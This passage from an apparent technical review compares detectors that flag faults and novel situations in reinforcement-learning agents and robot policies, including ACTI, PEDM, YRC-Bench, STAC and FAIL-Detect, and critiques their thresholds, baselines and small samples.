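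With the same kind of threshold as the other detectors, PEDM raises its first alarm after 12.5 steps instead of 272. These figures come from different faults and environments, but the threshold probably accounts for most of the change. The short delays are weaker evidence of detection than they seem, because the first alarm after the onset counts whatever caused it. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, a detector unaffected by the fault would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average if its scores were independent from step to step. If its false alarms came in runs of ten steps, it would take closer to 200. A fair baseline for each detector would be the time to its first false alarm in the matched clean run, counted from the same onset step.

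DEXTER+C, the version of DEXTER that accumulates its scores, takes 132 steps on average to detect a fault. But its threshold is set to give false alarms in 5% of clean *episodes*, so it would interrupt an operator far less often than the detectors that appear faster.

### Where ACTI's advantage comes from

The ACTI study changes one component at a time, which allows a rough division of the gains.

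| Component | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of scoring one | +0.040 | 4 steps later |
| Giving the models the action | +0.010 | 6 steps earlier |
| Comparing with the clean profile at each time step instead of one overall average | +0.009 | 16 steps earlier |
| Adding the reverse model to the forward model | −0.002 (not significant) | 2 steps later |

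The smoothing and calibration figures come from the middle fault size only, and the other two are averages over all five sizes. In the last row, the reverse model adds no measurable accuracy and slightly delays alarms, which undermines the idea the detector is named after. The study recommends using the forward model alone.

Calibrating each time step helps even though the matched-time comparison already controls for drift, because drift within the pooled steps can still blur a real difference, as in the example with the 10-point rise.

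ACTI's lead over Mahalanobis distance is 0.131. The separate effects of smoothing, actions and calibration add up to 0.059, less than half of that lead, although such effects need not add up exactly. In a more direct test, the study computes a Mahalanobis distance on the state and action together, then applies ACTI's calibration and 20-step average. This variant scores 0.862, which is 0.035 better than plain Mahalanobis distance. A detector that scores transitions without the action, using the same calibration and smoothing, scores 0.949.

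If we take the results at face value, about a quarter of the gap comes from ignoring time and actions, and most of the rest comes from scoring states instead of transitions. But the split varies a lot between environments. On Acrobot, the additions raise the Mahalanobis score from 0.645 to 0.871, but on the lander they lower it from 0.753 to 0.683.

This split applies to the four common faults. Two of them, random noise and zeroed readings, favour transition scores because they occur independently at every step. Nasvytis and colleagues had already criticised such faults as too easy for one-step prediction to detect. Correlated noise would probably increase the share due to smoothing.

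In the within-episode pilot, the gain from actions was 0.09 instead of 0.010. The pilot also used only one policy, but drift is a plausible cause of the difference. In a repeat of the test on clean runs with false labels, eight of the fifteen detectors separated "faulty" steps from normal ones. The eight included ACTI but not the variant without actions.

### Faults that the main comparison leaves out

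The four common faults are relatively easy for per-input detectors to catch. The study separately reports another fifteen pairs of environment and fault, including changes in the dynamics that passed the screening in only some environments. Mahalanobis distance averages 0.644 on these fifteen, compared with 0.827 in the main comparison. PEDM averages 0.790, and the transition detector without actions averages 0.840. The table shows six of the fifteen.

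| Environment and fault | Mahalanobis distance | PEDM | Transitions without actions | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, all changes of state scaled up | 0.545 | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.805 |
| Acrobot, all changes of state scaled up | 0.537 | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.96 |
| Lander, delayed observations | 0.504 | 0.733 | 0.517 | 0.68 |
| Breakout, delayed observations | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.662 | 0.680 |
| Acrobot, fault tied to one action | 0.501 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.630 |
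| Breakout, fault tied to one action | 0.419 | 0.600 | 0.897 | 0.894 |

In the first five rows, Mahalanobis distance is at or near chance, so these faults come close to the extreme case in which single observations carry no information. The last row, at 0.419, covers a version of the fault in which certain actions move the game less than they should. By Mahalanobis distance, these faulty states are *more* typical than the clean ones, so single observations do carry some evidence of this fault.

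Including actions raises the score by 0.010 on average, but the gain is much larger on the lander with delayed observations, where the transition detector scores 0.517 without the action and about 0.68 with it. On Breakout, actions make no difference even when the fault depends on one action. The policies are nearly deterministic, apart from 5% random actions in the discrete tasks and a little noise in the continuous ones.

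The 0.010 gap is therefore probably a low estimate for agents whose actions vary more or depend on memory, like those of the drone under integral control. The ACTI study suggests that more random policies might widen the gap, but testing this would have required training new policies and screening the faults again.

### Limits of the evidence

Three of the four common faults are edits to recordings of clean runs. The policy acts on correct observations in those runs, so feedback can neither hide nor amplify these faults. Only the stuck actuator tests what happens when a policy responds to its own mistakes. The average of 0.827 for Mahalanobis distance is therefore weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

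Every fault also lasts until the end of the episode, which favors an average over 20 steps. The average would lose this advantage if a fault lasted three steps. All the environments are simulators, and faults start at a fixed time.

These two studies also do not test the image detectors in their original form. The Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to the agent's raw observations, not to a trained network's features as Lee and colleagues did. A per-input score on the policy's internal features might do better or worse, but neither comparison includes a score from the policy's own network, such as policy entropy. The results show how much a detector loses by scoring one raw state at a time, which differs slightly from how badly a particular image method transfers.

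The same three people built the benchmark, wrote both papers and proposed the detector that ranked first. To avoid favouring it, they chose the three main comparisons before seeing any detector's results. They also reported that their central idea didn't work. They relaxed one rule after the screening, lowering the required number of common faults from six to four, but did so before running any detector.

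A more serious concern is that ACTI's scores are calibrated for each time step and averaged over 20 steps, while the scores of PEDM, its strongest rival, are neither. ACTI leads PEDM by 0.041, almost exactly what averaging adds to ACTI at the middle fault size. Averaging PEDM's scores over the same 20 steps would be an easy way to check how much of the lead remains.

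## Tests in which an alarm brings help, and tests on robots

The AUROCs in the simulator tests come from recorded runs in which an alarm had no effect. In use, a person takes the controls or the machine stops after an alarm, so the states that the detector would have scored next never occur. The AUROCs therefore don't measure how much an alarm helps.

Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step over 100 steps. Without help, it falls into a pit at step 61 and earns nothing more, but an expert who takes over for steps 58 to 60 can get it past the pit. Detector A flags every step from 61 onwards and none before. Detector B flags steps 58 to 60 and a random 10% of all other steps. If steps 58 to 100 of the recorded run are labelled faulty, A has an AUROC of 0.97 and B has 0.53.

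Suppose each alarm hands control to the expert for that step and deducts α points from the return. With A, the agent still falls, and the expert then spends 40 steps in the pit, so the net return is 60 − 40α. With B, the agent gets across and uses the expert for 12.7 steps on average, so the net return is 100 − 12.7α. At α = 0.5, the net return is 40 with A and about 94 with B. An agent that never asks for help gets 60, so A is worse than no detector despite its near-perfect AUROC.

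Help also changes which states the detector scores afterwards. An expert may steer through parts of the environment that the agent rarely reaches on its own. A novelty detector fitted to the agent's own runs could flag those states too, so control might never return to the agent.

### YRC-Bench

*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a novice agent can get help from an expert. YRC stands for "yield and request control". The novice and the expert share one body, such as a game character or a robot arm, and at each step a coordination policy decides which of them acts. The policy receives the current observation and the novice's internal features, but no information about how the expert decides. The expert is also absent during training.

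*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the work, describes the set-up and results in detail. It covers 19 environments in three groups, with test tasks that differ from the training tasks.

| Group | Environments | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (navigation on a grid) | 3 | Small grids, such as 5 × 5 | Larger grids, such as 8 × 8 |
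| Procgen (computer-generated video games) | 11 | Easy levels | Hard levels |
| CLIPort (a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions) | 5 | Familiar shapes and colours | New shapes and colours |

Each step on which the expert acts costs a fee, so the reward for that step becomes

r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α · R̄,

where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks. If the expert earns 10 points over a 500-step game, R̄ is 0.02, and at α = 0.5 each expert step costs 0.01. At α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert nets about zero. The benchmark measures the return at six values of α and summarises them by the area under the curve.

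Most of the detectors come from image classification. Five are confidence scores computed from the novice's output, including the maximum softmax probability and the entropy. The novelty detector is Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores each input by its distance from that point. Danesh and colleagues fitted it to the raw observations, the novice's hidden features, its action probabilities and every combination of the three. Simpler rules always call the expert, never call it, or call it at random with a fixed probability.

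They also trained a coordination policy by reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with the expert present. An operator could not do this before deployment, so they treat the policy's result as an upper bound.

A false-alarm rate doesn't determine which threshold gives the best return, and neither the expert nor the test tasks are available in advance. Danesh and colleagues therefore choose the threshold on the training tasks, where a deliberately undertrained novice stands in for the real novice and the real novice stands in for the expert. They then test the threshold that gives the highest return in this setup. Choosing a suitably weak stand-in requires knowing roughly how well the real novice does on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues dropped the environments for which they found no suitable stand-in, so the remaining 19 favour their method of choosing thresholds.

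One study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 coordination policies. No method performed best in all 19 environments, and even the most successful ones did so in only 3. Calling the expert at random, with the probability tuned in practice runs, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

Calling the expert at random can work without detecting anything. If the novice is stuck in front of a door and a single expert action would free it, calling the expert on 10% of steps frees it after ten steps on average. But the penalty for expert help is the same whether the expert takes over once for fifty steps or fifty times for one step. In a 500-step episode, random calls at 10% mean about 45 separate takeovers, which a human operator would be unlikely to accept.

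Danesh and colleagues report that confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, and they suggest that practitioners consider the simpler method. But their main text and appendix give incompatible versions of the Deep SVDD rule. In the main text, the expert takes control when an observation is far from the centre. In the appendix, this happens when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would summon the expert in the most familiar states. This may be only a writing error, but if the experiments followed the appendix, the comparison was unfair to Deep SVDD.

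The gap to the upper bound is more informative. When Danesh and colleagues replaced the candidate policies with policies learned on the test tasks, performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. Choosing the threshold perfectly instead of by rehearsal made little difference in most of them. On a task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, the best confidence score reached 0.73 and the weakest learned policy reached 0.83. Simple scores came close to the upper bound in three environments. In one of these, where the agent has to avoid lava, the best scores were a version of Deep SVDD that used the novice's features and the gap between the novice's top two action probabilities.

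As described, the learned policies also decide from the current observation and the novice's features, without memory of earlier steps. They do better because they learn when help improves the outcome. So in these environments, a decision based on a single step can work much better than a threshold on novelty or confidence, if the builder has the right training data.

The benchmark has no transition or sequence detectors, so it doesn't test whether memory would help. Its shifts also suit per-input detectors, because a bigger maze or a new colour appears in the observations from early on. Asking for help at random still did as well as using the borrowed scores in several environments, which is strong evidence that detecting a shift and knowing when to ask for help are different problems.

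### Checking a robot's plans against each other

Robot studies compare single-step and time-aware scores more directly. Many recent robot policies learn by imitation and sample a short plan of future actions from a learned distribution. They execute the first few actions and then plan again. Sentinel, the monitor in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, has a component called STAC that compares consecutive plans where they overlap. At each planning step, STAC draws a batch of possible plans, measures the statistical distance between this batch and the previous one, and adds the distance to a running total. A robot that keeps switching between ways to grasp a cup can look normal in every image and still accumulate a high total.

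STAC can miss a failure when a robot sticks consistently to a bad plan, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge whether the robot is making progress on its task. STAC may also raise false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which presents Sentinel again, notes that the sampled actions of such policies can vary greatly from one step to the next. This variation may be harmless, for example when the robot switches between two good ways around an obstacle.

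STAC also needs overlapping plans to compare. *FailureSpot* (2026) points out that the robot model OpenVLA outputs and executes one action at a time, so its plans don't overlap.

### FAIL-Detect: a single-step score with a threshold that follows time

Per-input scores look more promising if the problem is the threshold. A score that rises and falls with the phases of a task will raise false alarms under a fixed threshold, even if it separates good runs from bad ones at every moment. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this idea. Its method, FAIL-Detect, scores the robot's last two observations, in some versions together with the planned actions. Two observations show speed but not longer trends, so the score is close to a per-input one.

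The alarm goes off at step t if the score exceeds

μ_t + h · s_t,

where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at that step and s_t allows for their spread. Conformal calibration on whole successful runs sets h for a false-alarm rate of 5% per episode. As printed, the formula for h measures how far scores fall *below* the average, when it should measure how far they rise above it. This is presumably a typing error.

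Römer and colleagues also vary their thresholds over time, because their scores change considerably during a run and are often lowest at the start. They tried a simpler version that sets the threshold at each step to a high quantile of the clean scores at that step. Their false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover this version, because different clean runs could exceed the threshold at different steps.

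**The scores.** Xu and colleagues tested nine scores, six learned and three computed without training. The best, called logpZO, trains a network f to turn observation features O into Gaussian noise, and then computes

Z = O + f(O, 0), with score ‖Z‖².

They argue that Z should look like Gaussian noise for familiar observations, so a large ‖Z‖² means a low probability density. But if the noise in training is independent of the observation, it averages to zero, and the best prediction at this starting point is f(O, 0) = −O. A perfectly trained network would then give Z = 0 on familiar data, and the score would measure the network's error, which grows where it has had no training. That would make logpZO closely related to random network distillation, the other score that did best in their simulations.

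The four simulated tasks are putting a square nut on a rod, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. One type of policy had 1,000 test runs per task in normal conditions and 2,000 in which the camera jumped up by 10 cm during the run. A second, slower type had 125 and 250 runs. In the two real tasks, a two-armed robot had to fold a towel twice, or set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill. Each test on the real robot had 20 or 50 runs.

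The best balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm) was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures seem to average the best score in each setting, so choosing one score in advance would give worse results. If the false-alarm rate really were 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean catching 57% of the failures.

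In simulation, logpZO, a nearly per-input score, had the best accuracy in 9 or 10 of the 16 comparisons (the paper gives both numbers). STAC, which adds up evidence over the whole run, was best in 4. This result counts against the idea that memory is always necessary. But STAC ran with its original fixed threshold and without Sentinel's vision-language model. It also scores actions, while logpZO scores observations, so the two methods differ in more than memory.

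The score most like an image detector did worse. It measures the distance from the policy's visual features to the nearest of 64 cluster centres from the training data. With the same time-varying threshold as logpZO, it was never the most accurate in simulation, and it came first in only 1 of 12 comparisons on the robot. A time-varying threshold is evidently not enough to make every per-input score accurate.

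### What the time-varying threshold adds

A researcher could measure how much the threshold contributes by running the same per-input score with a fixed threshold and with a time-varying one. Xu and colleagues report this comparison only for STAC.

| Task and conditions | Steps in a typical completed run | Steps to alarm, fixed threshold | Steps to alarm, time-varying | Weighted accuracy, fixed | Weighted accuracy, time-varying |
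|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut, normal | 151 | 352 | 119 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Nut, camera moved | 195 | 373 | 118 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Hammer, normal | 469 | 655 | 313 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Hammer, camera moved | 484 | 638 | 241 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Frame, normal | 480 | 662 | 295 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Frame, camera moved | 505 | 675 | 304 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Can, normal | 116 | 384 | 306 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Can, camera moved | 116 | 386 | 208 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

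The time-varying threshold gave earlier alarms in all eight settings and higher accuracy in five. Three of the five accuracy gains were 0.03 or less, and two of the three losses were large. Similarly, in the simulator study of ACTI, calibrating each time step brought alarms forward by 16 steps but raised AUROC by only 0.009.

Some of the speed-up may reflect failures that the slower detectors missed. The printed formula for detection time averages over all test runs, so if a run without an alarm counts at its full length, a detector that rarely goes off will have a long average detection time.

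The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. The formula weights accuracy on failed runs by the share of runs that succeed, and accuracy on successful runs by the share that fail. At least 90% of the runs on the nut task succeeded in normal conditions, so a detector that flagged every run would score 0.90 or more. If the formula is a mistake and the figures are ordinary accuracy, a detector that never flagged a run would get the same score. Either way, the 0.76 in the first row is lower than one of these trivial detectors would score.

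A stopwatch is another useful baseline, because a failure detector that goes off later than a stopwatch would isn't worth using. On the nut task in normal conditions, completed runs took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If these times are roughly Gaussian, an alarm at step 184 would interrupt 5% of successful runs and catch every run that never finishes. STAC goes off much later than that with a fixed threshold and earlier with a time-varying one. On the can task, a stopwatch set at step 139 would beat both versions.

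On the real robot, the time-varying threshold often failed when conditions changed. Xu and colleagues calibrated it on successful runs in normal conditions, then crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it, or swapped the cleaning towel for a green one. In these tests most of the scores became less accurate, and at times they flagged almost every run. Between 52% and 76% of the runs succeeded, so many of these alarms were false.

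Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but an operator who already has such runs no longer faces a novel situation. Xu and colleagues suggest that the flagged successes, which were often slow and jerky, should perhaps count as failures. That may be right for some of them, but it changes the definition of failure to match the detector's output, and an operator might still count a run as a success if the towel ends up folded.

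A per-input score can work well with a threshold that varies over time, as FAIL-Detect's best score does. The threshold corrects for how scores normally change during a task, but it does not help the detector distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, and the score still cannot add up weak evidence over many steps. Römer and colleagues found the same weakness when a single-step novelty score flagged most of their successful runs. Xu and colleagues list FAIL-Detect's lack of long-term memory as a limitation, and add that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

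### Newer robot detectors

Later detectors have moved away from scoring novelty alone. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the internal features of general-purpose robot models, using both successful and failed runs. It assumes that these features carry information about success and failure that is similar across tasks, so a detector trained on some tasks should work on others. *SAFE* tests this on tasks absent from the detector's training, using three robot models, in simulation and on real robots. It reports the best trade-off between accuracy and detection time among the methods it compared. Because the detector learns from failures, this result doesn't show that a novelty score would work.

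*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* combines its time-varying threshold with a failure score computed from the whole run so far. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead uses a fixed threshold for each task, set at the 90% quantile of the highest scores in the calibration runs. It averages detection time only over the failures that the detector caught, and warns that a detector which goes off on very few runs, or instantly on all of them, can have a short detection time and still be useless. For example, a detector that caught only one failure in fifty, at step 3, would have an average detection time of 3 steps.

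*FailureSpot* measures an alarm's timing against the step where the failure began, which human annotators mark in each failed run. If the robot fumbles, recovers and completes the task, the annotators also mark when it recovered. This is a clear improvement over labelling the whole run, which would count an alarm during the fumble as false. The marked start can still come after the failure has become unavoidable.

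### Small samples and staged faults

The robot results are based on very few failures. In 50 towel-folding runs under normal conditions, the robot failed twice, so the share of failures caught could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and catching or missing one failure changed the balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. With the green towel, one policy failed in 12 of 50 runs. If a detector caught about three-quarters of those failures, the standard error of its detection rate would be about 13 percentage points, larger than many of the differences between methods.

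Some of the robot thresholds also used only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs to set the width of the band. Guaranteeing a 5% false-alarm rate takes at least 19 runs, and with 13, even the highest threshold that the data support can guarantee only a 7% rate. STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the robot tests. Their hardware results therefore don't compare a nearly per-input score with one that has memory of the whole run.

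Researchers also staged the disturbances, by pulling at a towel or moving a camera. Nobody knows how closely these match the disturbances a robot encounters in a home or a warehouse, and the studies include almost no records of alarms from robots in everyday use. Researchers have to let a flagged run continue to find out whether it would have failed, so these accuracy figures don't show whether acting on the alarm would have prevented a failure.

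Failures are also likely to be rarer in use than in these tests, where up to 55% of runs failed, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. If a robot failed in 1% of its runs, and a detector caught 57% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate per episode, only about one in ten of its alarms would be correct.
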